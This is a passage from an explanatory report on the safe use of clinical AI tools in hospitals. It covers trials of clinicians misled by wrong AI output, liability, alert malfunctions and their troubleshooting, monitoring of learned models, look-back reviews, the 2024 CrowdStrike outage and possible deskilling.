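A policy can easily leave out protection for the person who objects. AHRQ's advice to hospital leaders on staff concerns, for example, doesn't mention retaliation. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health, told Scientific American that when she and her colleagues questioned a new wearable monitor, they felt others saw them as resistant to technology. Her union's contract at least gave her the right to a formal discussion with management before the launch.

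A workable clause would protect from discipline anyone who in good faith pauses a treatment triggered by the tool, calls the doctor and records the reason. The protection should apply even if the objection turns out to be mistaken, because a nurse has to decide before anyone knows whether it is right. It should not cover someone who abandons the patient or calls nobody. The hospital should keep individual override counts out of staff appraisals and have a lawyer check the clause against employment law and union contracts.

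### Whether clinicians can tell bad output from good

Hart could tell that something was wrong because he could see a plastic tube. Many wrong outputs come with no such clue, and experiments show that clinicians often follow them.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an older randomised trial. Between April 2022 and January 2023, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

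Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they used a standard model with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not fix this. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff will spot a bad prediction just because the screen shows what it was based on.

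Several newer experiments used large language models, which generate text, so their results apply only partly to sepsis scores. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases, and about 70 percent did. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors planted in them. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though they had been trained and were free to ignore the chatbot.

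Citations can make physicians trust a model more, whether or not it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with a language model's help. When the model's answer carried a citation that seemed to support it, physicians who had disagreed with a correct answer accepted it 77 percent of the time, up from 34 percent. But they resisted wrong answers only 35 percent of the time, down from 92 percent.

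Nurses see most ward alerts first, but fewer of these experiments include them. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports on 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses who judged how likely patients were to need urgent care. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent and inaccurate ones made it drop sharply, according to *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary by AONL, the US organisation for nurse leaders. The task is close to real ward monitoring, but almost all the participants were students.

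Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

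In one recent trial, AI rarely made clinicians less accurate, mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answer in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 percent. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 observations, and in 12 observations pathologists did worse because they adopted its error, which is about one for every ten wrong predictions. The same low rate of harm can't be assumed for a sepsis tool whose alerts are false three times in four.

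Two experiments come closer to Hart's situation, because they tested advice on fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote the AI's advice and made some of it unsafe by setting doses far too high or too low. Doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 percent for the unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion.

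These results probably make the doctors look better at catching unsafe advice than they would be in practice. The doses were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the tool on patients in real time. Eye-tracking, which worked for 19 of them, showed that they looked longer at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong.

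The mock nurse also made three scripted attempts to change each doctor's decision about unsafe advice. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and let the unsafe treatment go ahead. The doctors outranked the nurse, but Hart was resisting the person in charge of his shift, so a hospital can't use the experiment to estimate how many of its nurses would hold out as he did.

The other experiment shows that clinicians can also get some benefit from bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first tested a treatment model on the records of 6,928 past patients. They estimated that, overall, following the model would have led to better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions, but not in patients with abnormal values in several organ systems. They then gave 228 US critical care physicians up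 to six complex cases each and had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment.

Physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment in 47.1 percent of decisions. Those who saw a single recommendation did so in 56.3 percent, although always following it would have produced an optimal choice in only 31.8 percent. The gain over unaided physicians was small enough to be due to chance. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, with a little more or less fluid or vasopressor, and these adjusted plans were far more likely to be optimal than other choices. The doctor in Hart's story similarly kept the urgency of the protocol but replaced the fluids with a drug.

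Physicians in this group also chose the exact treatment the AI recommended much more often than unaided physicians did (26.8 percent against 8.0), and Sivaraman and colleagues found no significant drop in how often they did so when the advice was poor. Clinicians seem good at rejecting output that is extreme or conflicts with evidence in front of them, but much worse at rejecting plausible errors.

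### Who answers for faults that clinicians can't see

St. Rose and many other hospitals treat clinical judgment as the main safeguard. Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that its monitoring tools support clinicians and that care teams still make the decisions. The best argument for this is that clinicians have information the software lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, cites how a patient answers questions and walks. Beebe says nurses at UC Davis noticed the sickest patients much faster than the wearable monitor did. The hospital said only that the monitor's alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

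Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, a white paper by researchers from York and Bradford, object that this makes clinicians a "liability sink", drawing blame away from the people who built and bought the tool. Their evidence comes from simulated consultations in which NHS clinicians treated actors playing diabetic or pregnant patients, with advice from a mock AI.

Lawton and colleagues start from the point that wrong output usually looks defensible, and the clinician has no control over how the tool produced it. If she rejects it and the patient comes to harm, a lawyer will ask why. She is still likely to be liable if she follows it and harm results, because UK product liability law dates from the 1980s and is hard to apply to AI developers. The EU has reformed its rules, but the reform doesn't apply in Britain. Following the tool can then seem safer for her,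 whatever she thinks is best for the patient. The paper cites research in which jurors found it more reasonable for a doctor to accept even an unusual AI recommendation than to reject one. Lawton and colleagues expect clinicians who feel trapped to stop using the tools, which is the "off-switch" of the title.

Disagreeing with a tool was also harder in practice than surveys suggest. The white paper cites a survey of 929 UK doctors in which 54 percent felt confident ignoring AI advice they disagreed with. In the simulations, however, one clinician said such advice "made me second guess myself quite a lot".

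Supporters of clinical judgment can reply that only clinicians can stop a wrong treatment within minutes, while a developer's liability only compensates for harm afterwards. They can also question the white paper's main remedy, that AI tools should give clinicians information but no recommendations until the law changes. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw one plain recommendation made optimal decisions 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent for those who saw only a list of treatments to avoid.

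The white paper answers both points. It proposes that developers and others share liability with clinicians, which it calls "clinician responsibility plus", and doesn't ask for clinicians to be exempt. Its case for information-only tools is partly about who gets blamed, which an experiment with written cases can't settle. A list of treatments to avoid is also quite different from the risk figures that the clinicians in its simulations preferred.

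Hart's case shows a gap in the remedy, though. The sepsis flag was only information, but the hospital turned it into something close to an order by tying fluid treatment to it, and it could have done the same with any risk score.

The two positions suit different kinds of fault. A clinician can reasonably be held responsible for missing a dialysis catheter she could have seen, but the tool owner and the developer should answer for a dead laboratory feed, a badly chosen threshold or a biased training set. A hospital can't decide whom a court will hold liable, but it can set the rules for its own internal reviews. The policy should say that reviewers will judge a clinician on what she could have known at the time, and that they won't excuse her merely for agreeing with the tool or fault her merely for disagreeing with it. As Lawton and colleagues recommend, it should also state explicitly that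 staff are not expected to defer to the tool.

### Why the override rate misleads on its own

Even when staff override most alerts, the override rate alone does not show that the tool is bad or that the staff are careless, though managers who see it tend to conclude one or the other.

Suppose two wards each get 100 sepsis alerts, 25 of them for patients who have sepsis, and each ward overrides 75. On the first ward, the nurses and doctors examine every patient and override only the 75 false alarms, which is perfect work with an ordinary sepsis tool. On the second, busy staff dismiss three alerts in four without looking, including about 19 of the 25 for patients with sepsis. The second ward's practice is dangerous, but its override rate is 75 percent, the same as the first ward's.

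The override rate is also a poor measure of a tool's safety. In a simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors stopped 83 percent of unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of safe ones. If clinicians everywhere did the same, a tool that gave unsafe advice 5 percent of the time would have an override rate of about 32 percent. If it gave unsafe advice four times as often, or 20 percent of the time, the override rate would rise only to about 40 percent, and a change of staff could also explain that increase.

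A low override rate isn't good news by itself either, since automation bias would produce one. Reviewers should therefore read a sample of both accepted and overridden alerts and check what each patient turned out to have. They should also measure how much work the alerts create. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, and hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Even a correct override there takes a nurse away from patients already known to be at high risk.

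### Checks that take a minute

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, an August 2026 guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, such as what the model predicts, what it was compared with and who is accountable when it fails. A committee should ask most of them before the hospital buys the tool. A nurse responding to an alert has time for about four checks. No trial has yet tested the set proposed below.

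1. Is this the right patient? Compare the name and date of birth on the alert with the wristband. Mix-ups are most likely just after an arrival or a transfer, when staff may have the wrong record open.

2. Are the inputs current? Look at the times of the latest vital signs and laboratory results. Hart's alert appeared while the ambulance crew was still handing over, so hardly any tests from that visit could have been back. If a key value is old, missing or plainly wrong, repeat the measurement and disregard the score until it updates.

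3. Is the tool meant for patients like this one? The clinician can't be expected to remember the answer for every tool, so the tool owner should put the main exclusions on the alert screen, for example children, pregnant women or patients on dialysis. If the patient belongs to an excluded group, the score counts for nothing in either direction.

4. Does the output agree with the examination? It helps to look at the patient before looking at the score, because a number seen first tends to pull one's judgment towards it. If the two disagree, the clinician should act on the examination and call the doctor. If the patient looks ill and the score is low, the call is just as urgent.

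## Brigham and Women's failed alerts: how to troubleshoot wrong or missing output

In February 2013 Adam Wright, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, was demonstrating the hospital's outpatient record system when an alert failed to appear. It should have reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken amiodarone for at least a year, because the heart rhythm drug often makes the thyroid underactive. Several test patients met the conditions, but none triggered the alert. The drug's internal code had changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, and nobody had updated the alert.

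*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes this fault and three others at the same hospital. All four affected rule-based alerts, for which a person writes the conditions, such as "on amiodarone for a year, no thyroid test in the past year". None involved a model that learned from past data. But most of the faults arose in the codes, software and services around the rule, and a learned model depends on those too.

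### Four faults at one hospital

| Alert | Cause | Duration | How it came to light | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New drug code, old code in the rule | Over three years | By chance, in a demonstration | 9,774 missing alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two extra conditions in the rule, apparently added by mistake | 850 days | Researchers graphed all 201 active alerts | 176,708 missing alerts |
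| All reminders | A software upgrade | A few days | Many users complained immediately | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | An outside drug classification service failed after a server restart | 19 days | Users complained almost immediately | 69,592 extra alerts |

The researchers estimated the effects by fitting a trend to the alert counts from normal periods and comparing it with the actual counts. The number of patients affected was smaller than the number of alerts, because the same alert can appear each time someone opens a chart.

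The amiodarone fault was hard to see even on a graph. Patients already taking the drug kept code 40 in their records, so their alerts continued. New patients had code 7099, but the rule would not have produced alerts for them in their first year anyway. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones replaced them.

The lead alert stopped abruptly, but the cause took longer to trace. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should match, so both conditions were always false and the alert could never appear. The hospital's manually kept change log showed no edit to this rule since 2006. An automatic log did record edits, but a software fault had scrambled their order, so the researchers had to restore backup tapes from before and after the change. By then the alert was working again, because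 someone had removed the conditions in 2011, also without recording it.

The other two faults produced extra alerts, which users noticed at once. After the upgrade, alerts in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy suggested a mammogram and a Pap smear. The antiplatelet alert recommended prescribing drugs such as aspirin to heart patients who already took them. The teams involved needed most of three weeks to find the cause of the antiplatelet fault because the alert's rule was correct and the broken part belonged to another system.

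### How often alerts malfunction

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, who are responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 19 saw them at least yearly. The most common causes were upgrades to the record software and changes to codes or data fields, with 18 mentions each. Twenty-four officers had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reports on how the alerts were performing. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users. The sample is small and came from a mailing list, where people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer.

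A larger collection followed two years later. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, sorted 68 cases from 14 US sites into a taxonomy built on four questions:

| Question | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| What caused it? | Rule built wrongly 14, rule designed wrongly 11, new code or term 10, defect in the record software 10, move between test and live systems 7, changed values or units 6, outside service 4, other 6 |
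| How did it come to light? | User report 37, alert counts 17, reasons for overrides 5, testing 5, other 4 |
| When did it start? | At launch 37, later 31 |
| What was the effect? | Alerts for the wrong patients 33, missing alerts 18, wrong text or action 14, slow record system 3 |

Missing alerts are probably more common than these figures suggest, because users mostly report alerts that they can see. More than half the faults dated from launch, so a hospital that only looks for recent changes will overlook many of them. Override reasons can also reveal faults. At one site, staff kept dismissing an insulin alert with comments like "Patient already received insulin", which led a researcher to an error in the rule.

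### Which faults carry over to learned models

Two hospitals have published unusually detailed accounts of running a machine learning model. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Both teams ran into faults similar to those at the Brigham.

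| Fault | Published example | What it can do to a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Changed codes | Mayo's laboratory adopted a new code for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, and the model seemed to receive fewer and fewer results | The model treats a completed test as not done |
| Changed units or scales | A record system switched weights from pounds to kilograms (rule-based); St. Michael's had to rescale troponin after adopting a more sensitive test | A normal value counts as extreme, or an extreme one as normal |
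| Missing feed | Changes to a store of diagnosis codes broke one of the Mayo model's queries | The software fills the gap with an old or average value |
| Stale data | A late overnight database update caused errors in Mayo's morning scores | The score describes the patient's condition yesterday |
| Upgrade | The Mayo model produced errors after an upgrade of the Epic record | Inputs that worked the day before disappear or change meaning |
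| Wrong patient population | A vaccine alert for adults appeared only for children (rule-based); St. Michael's moved patients and created new teams during the pandemic, so it had to check that CHARTwatch still picked the right ones | The tool scores patients it was not built for, or skips some that it should score |

The last fault overlaps with dataset shift, but it can happen overnight, through a mistake in a list of wards.

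These faults are often harder to notice in learned models than in rules. A rule that lacks an input tends to stop appearing or to appear for everybody, as the antiplatelet alert did, while a learned model usually still returns a believable number. CHARTwatch, for example, fills a gap with the patient's last known value or, if there is none, with an average. It also uses the time since each measurement as an input. That is good practice for ordinary gaps, but if the laboratory feed failed, a patient could look stable and in no need of testing.

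The faulty part is also harder to find in a large set of decision trees. The Brigham researchers could read the restored lead rule and see the two stray conditions. Nobody can read that many trees this way, so staff have to compare inputs and outputs.

### Silent failure

In a silent failure, output stops or becomes wrong with nothing on the screen to show it. In one case from the 2018 taxonomy, a hospital sent its imaging orders to an outside service that checked whether each scan was appropriate. For four days no answers came back, no alerts appeared and nobody complained. The hospital found out because automated monitoring detected that the alert had dropped from over 1,000 a day to zero.

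A learned model can also fail silently while it keeps running. At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, an algorithm that predicts the risk of death prompts oncologists to discuss end-of-life preferences with their patients. A routine check found that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt that discussion.

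Counting alerts reveals a stopped program quickly only if the tool alerts often. CHARTwatch sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day, and on 56 of its first 584 days it sent none. If silent days occur independently, two in a row happen by chance about 1 percent of the time and three in a row about 0.1 percent, so the hospital would have to wait two or three days before silence suggested a fault. Counting scores would be faster. CHARTwatch ran hourly on about 84 patients, which should give some 2,000 scores a day, so a stopped program would show up within an hour or two. Mayo's team watches a graph of prediction counts for its model, which makes about 80,000 predictions a day.

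Counting scores would still miss a fault like the amiodarone one, where the software runs normally while one input gradually disappears. To catch that, the hospital has to track how many input values are missing, how old they are and whether their usual range has changed. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) compared the performance of four clinical AI systems in live use with their performance before launch. Missing inputs and late data revealed problems early, while measures based on patient outcomes lagged. The study covers one organisation and doesn't name the systems, so it is better evidence for monitoring inputs than for any particular limit.

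Mayo's routine is simple enough for other hospitals to copy. Four people take monthly turns checking the model every Monday and Thursday, which usually takes 5 to 10 minutes. They compare the last two weeks of data for each of the 126 inputs with the training data, starting with the inputs that most affect the model's predictions. This schedule suits a palliative care tool, but a sepsis tool also needs an automatic alarm because a patient could deteriorate before the next check. At St. Michael's, every program emails the team when it fails, and CHARTwatch may fall back on earlier data only if they are at most three hours old.

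Many hospitals do much less monitoring. Interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found that most institutions monitored their models ad hoc, and one informatician recalled an early rule of "just check it once a year at least". Little evidence shows which routine works best. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a research review, found that few studies had examined live monitoring directly.

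The Brigham discovered its oldest fault because invented patients who should have triggered an alert did not. As a simple ongoing test, a hospital could keep a few such patients permanently in its live system, hidden from clinical lists, and have a program check every hour that they still get the right scores. This would catch a broken calculation or a lost alert, but not a laboratory feed that fails only for real patients.

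### The troubleshooting sequence

The sequence below is a proposal based on these cases. No study has compared it with a different order of steps. Staff can stop once they have confirmed the cause.

1. Protect the patient. The clinician examines the patient, disregards the doubtful output and acts on the findings. This comes first because an investigation can take weeks, as it did with the antiplatelet alert.

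2. Save the output and its inputs. Take a screenshot and note the time, the patient, the tool's version and the values it used. The tool may soon calculate a new score, and a corrected laboratory result may replace the one that caused the problem. A hospital that skips this step may end up restoring backups, as the Brigham did.

3. See whether one patient or many are affected. The tool owner looks at other patients on the same ward, with the same laboratory or in the same hour. One odd score suggests a typing error or the wrong chart. Thirty suggest a shared cause, and the owner should then warn every unit and consider disabling the tool during the investigation.

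4. Check the data feed. IT confirms that every input is arriving, that it is recent and that the values are plausible. This is quick, and it is where the fault is most likely to be: most of the errors that Mayo's team met came from databases, servers and other infrastructure.

5. Check recent changes. Ask the laboratory, the pharmacy, IT and the developer what they changed since the last output that looked right. Compare their answers with the settings that are actually running, because the change log may be incomplete.

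6. Rerun the saved case on the previous version. If the old version gives a sensible score from the same inputs, the new version is the likely cause. If both give the same absurd score, go back to the inputs.

7. Compare with a reference set, a few dozen saved cases whose correct scores the developer has confirmed. This step can find faults that have existed since launch, for which there is no recent change to discover and no healthy older version. Run the set in the live system if possible, since some rules in the taxonomy worked in the test system and failed in the live one.

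8. Call the developer, with the saved case and the results so far. The hospital can then ask a precise question instead of reporting that "the AI is acting up".

The first two steps can't wait, because a patient may deteriorate and evidence may be lost. The third shows how urgent the remaining steps are. Those go from quick checks of common causes to slower checks of rarer ones.

The hospital should call the developer last only if it can do the earlier steps itself. Wright and colleagues note that their own access was unusually good, and that hospitals with commercial record systems often can't see the source code or run an old version. If the hospital can't do the earlier steps, or whenever patients may be at risk, the tool owner should call the developer after step 3 while continuing with the other checks. The purchase contract should also give the hospital access to the previous version.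 *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, also recommends version control, a prepared way to roll back a change, and suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable.

Retraining the model doesn't belong in the troubleshooting sequence. Faust and colleagues advise teams to fix faults in the data supply first. If Mayo had retrained its model while the troponin results were missing, the model could have learned a false pattern from the gap. The repair was to link the new code to the old input.

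Ward staff need to know a tool's status during troubleshooting, which Mayo shows with four colours. Blue means normal operation, and green means a small change in the display. Yellow means performance may be weaker, for example because scores are a day old, and clinicians decide whether to use the tool. Red means staff should not use the tool until someone has fixed it. A hospital also has to decide who makes repairs when the usual staff are away. During the pandemic, with IT staff on furlough, faults that Mayo normally fixed the same day took up to a week to fix.

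### A worked example: a unit error

Suppose a hospital's tool for predicting deterioration uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail. The tool expects milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and a healthy adult has about 1. Then an outside laboratory starts sending results in micromoles per litre (µmol/L), which makes the numbers about 88 times as large. A healthy man awaiting a hernia operation has a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL, which arrives as 80.

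For a patient who is otherwise normal, this invented tool calculates

log-odds = −4 + 0.5 × creatinine

and converts the result into a risk of 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

| What the tool uses | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, the correct value | −3.55 | 3% |
| 80, read as mg/dL | 36 | 100% |
| 80, cut down to an upper limit of 5 | −1.5 | 18% |

The tool gives the man a risk of 100 percent, but the nurse examines him and finds him well. She reports the score and saves a screenshot. The tool owner finds 30 other patients at 100 percent, all with blood samples from the same laboratory. IT sees that that laboratory's creatinine values have jumped from around 1 to around 80, and the laboratory confirms that it changed its reporting units at six that morning. IT converts the units, and the tool owner runs the reference set to check that the correction hasn't broken anything else.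 They don't need to try the previous version of the tool, because it would have made the same mistake.

The third row describes the more dangerous problem. Many developers limit extreme inputs so that one typing error can't produce an absurd score. The training data for CHARTwatch contained a body temperature of 6,932 °C and a systolic blood pressure of 16,070. Pou-Prom and colleagues limited every measurement to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles, which for temperature was 34.8 to 38.3 °C. But this also changes an impossible reading of 6,932 °C to 38.3 °C, which looks like a real mild fever.

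In the invented hospital, the limit makes the tool report a risk of 18 percent, which no nurse would question. If the alert threshold is 15 percent, the tool now alerts for every patient whose blood goes to that laboratory. It also can't distinguish healthy kidneys from failing ones, because nearly every result in the new units is above 5 and counts as 5.

The tool should therefore check the original value before trimming it. If a creatinine value is impossible or the laboratory's average has suddenly changed, the tool should warn IT and show staff "no reliable score: check creatinine". More patients will have no score for a while, but staff are more likely to assess a patient whose score is visibly missing than one whose score is wrong but believable.

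### When the output is generated text

Some tools write text, such as a summary of a patient's history. Their faults need the same sequence, with three changes.

A team at Mass General Brigham tested an application meant to help genetic counsellors find research on DNA variants. It gave different results when they asked the same question several times in a short period, Sandy Aronson, a technology executive there, told Scientific American. A correct answer on a rerun therefore doesn't show that the first error was a one-off or that someone has fixed the fault. If an error appears in one run out of ten, a single rerun will look fine 90 percent of the time. Staff need 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error again, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. Saving the original text matters even more than saving a score, since nobody may be able to reproduce the text.

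Errors in summaries can also be hard to notice. Anyone would see that a temperature of 6,932 °C is wrong, but a summary that omits a fever reads as well as one that includes it. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said that language models summarising patients' histories had a 35 percent error rate even in the best case. The article doesn't explain what counted as an error, and it dates from Robert Califf's time as head of the US Food and Drug Administration, which ended in January 2025, so newer models may do better. Whatever the error rate, a reviewer has to check that each statement in the summary has a source in the record. The reviewer also has to check that the summary includes each important fact in the record, which takes longer and is easier to forget.

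The third change is that the previous version may no longer exist. A developer may build its product on another company's language model and replace that model without altering anything the hospital can see. The hospital's contract should require notice before such a change, a version label on every output and access to the old version for an agreed period. The hospital should also keep a reference set of invented records, each with a list of facts that a summary must contain and statements it must not make. Staff should run each record several times, on a fixed schedule and after every announced change, and note how often errors occur. They should not require the wording to match last month's, because two correct summaries can differ.

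### The look-back review

The Brigham repaired the amiodarone alert within a day, but repairing an alert does not identify the patients it missed earlier. Finding them requires a look-back review, a search for patients who may have been harmed while the tool was faulty. The procedure here is a proposal, illustrated with the Brigham cases.

The review should start from the date of the fault, which may be years before the first complaint. The amiodarone code changed in November 2009. The alert applied only after a year of treatment, so the first missing reminders would date from about November 2010. If the date of the fault is uncertain, the hospital should use the earliest plausible date.

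Reviewers then need a list of affected patients. A missing alert leaves no record, so they have to search for patients who should have triggered one. For amiodarone, that means everyone with drug code 7099 who has taken the drug for at least a year and has had no thyroid test in the past year. The estimate of 9,774 missing alerts gives only a rough idea of the scale and doesn't identify these patients.

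The most urgent cases are those in which the hospital can still act. For example, it can order an overdue thyroid test this week. The children who missed a reminder for a lead test at age two were older by the time the researchers found the fault, but the reminders for three- and four-year-olds had kept working, so some may have been tested later. Reviewers could set those children aside and contact the families of the rest.

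By the time reviewers look into missed sepsis alerts, the episodes are over, so they check whether treatment came late. They may have few charts to read. A hospital with 40 sepsis cases a month that loses its alerts for ten days would expect about 13 cases in that time, and a tool with 60 percent sensitivity would have flagged about eight of them. If about a fifth of those eight patients had not yet received timely antibiotics, as at Michigan, the missing alerts might have mattered for about two. Reviewers can't know in advance which patients those were, so they should read all 13 charts.

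Extra alerts can cause harm too. After the antiplatelet fault, reviewers would look for patients who received a second antiplatelet drug during those 19 days. After a unit error, they would look for treatment that staff started because of a false score.

The hospital's patient safety office should lead the review, with the tool owner supplying the data. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that safety leaders were mostly unaware of malfunctions that ordinary users knew about. The office also has the authority to contact patients, and it should notify those whose care suffered, following the same rules as for any other medical error. This work depends on the tool's saved scores, inputs and version labels, so the policy should set how long to keep them. Keeping them for three years would not have covered the whole amiodarone fault.

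## The 2024 CrowdStrike outage: shutting a tool off and working without it

Some faults are so dangerous that staff should shut the tool off before looking for the cause. In *Recommendations to ensure safety of AI in real-world clinical care*, Sittig and Singh (2024) recommend that hospitals let authorised staff disable a malfunctioning AI system at any hour and give them clear instructions for doing so. They also recommend written procedures for working without the system, like those hospitals already have for electronic record outages. The EU AI Act similarly requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system. Sittig and Singh based their advice on expert opinion, earlier literature and their own experience with health software, according to UTHealth Houston's *New guidance for ensuring AI safety in clinical care published in JAMA* (2024). Their paper is two pages long, so hospitals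 still have to work out the details.

### What hospitals lost on 19 July 2024

Many hospitals had to use their downtime procedures four months before that advice appeared. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers. Those that installed it crashed, and someone had to repair each one by hand.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the outage's effect on US hospitals from outside their networks. The researchers were already scanning hospital networks for signs of ransomware. Every hospital in the study used Epic's health record system and had a public connection point where other software can request record data. The researchers probed the hospitals' internet addresses every 3 hours and the connection points every 2.5 hours, from two weeks before the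 outage to two weeks after. They counted a disruption when the number of responding addresses moved at least two standard deviations from its usual level, or when a connection point stopped responding.

Immediately after the update, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34 percent) showed a disruption. Only 93 of them showed it on both measures. The connection points had failed about 6 times a day before the outage, and on 19 July they failed 128 times. The median failure lasted 5.1 hours. The address scans gave a similar picture, with 58 percent back within 6 hours and 8 percent out for more than 48. (Those two percentages fit a total of 553, the number of hospitals the address scans flagged.)

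The researchers then looked up what each of 1,098 disrupted services did. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including imaging systems, fetal monitors and portals where staff read patient records. Another 169 supported hospital operations. More than half of the 1,098 were either irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

The study did not count predictive tools, though the researchers say some hospitals probably lost decision support along with the record. They also didn't ask clinicians whether the record still worked inside the building, and they had no data on patient outcomes. Their figures therefore don't show how many sepsis tools stopped, which wards had a fallback procedure or whether it worked.

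The list of lost services is still useful for writing a shut-off policy. It includes email, staff schedules, remote access tools and virtual private networks, which many hospitals would rely on to shut a tool off at night, when an IT person would log in from home and the tool's owner would email the wards. The policy should therefore give someone on site a way to disable the tool, and every ward should keep the phone numbers on paper.

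Most of these disruptions ended within a shift, but *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful cyberattack at more than 24 days. Nurses can take on extra screening for one night, but not for three weeks without more staff. An attack on one hospital can also affect its neighbours. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. Visits rose from 6,114 in the period before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. A tool that is working properly could produce unusual numbers of alerts in such a month because the patients have changed.

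### Whether staff can still do the work unaided

A fallback procedure assumes that staff can still do the tool's job. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025).

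The researchers used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

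Chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop, but the study had no control group, and other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The choice of patients could also have affected the results. After the launch, 734 of the 1,382 procedures used AI, and if doctors tended to use it for patients who were more likely to have growths, the detection rate in the remaining procedures would be lower even if the doctors had lost no skill.

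The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had not expected the drop to be larger at centres with higher starting rates. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern too, since a centre with an unusually good first three months will probably do worse in the next three. In their reply to letters about the study, they call it hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

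| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
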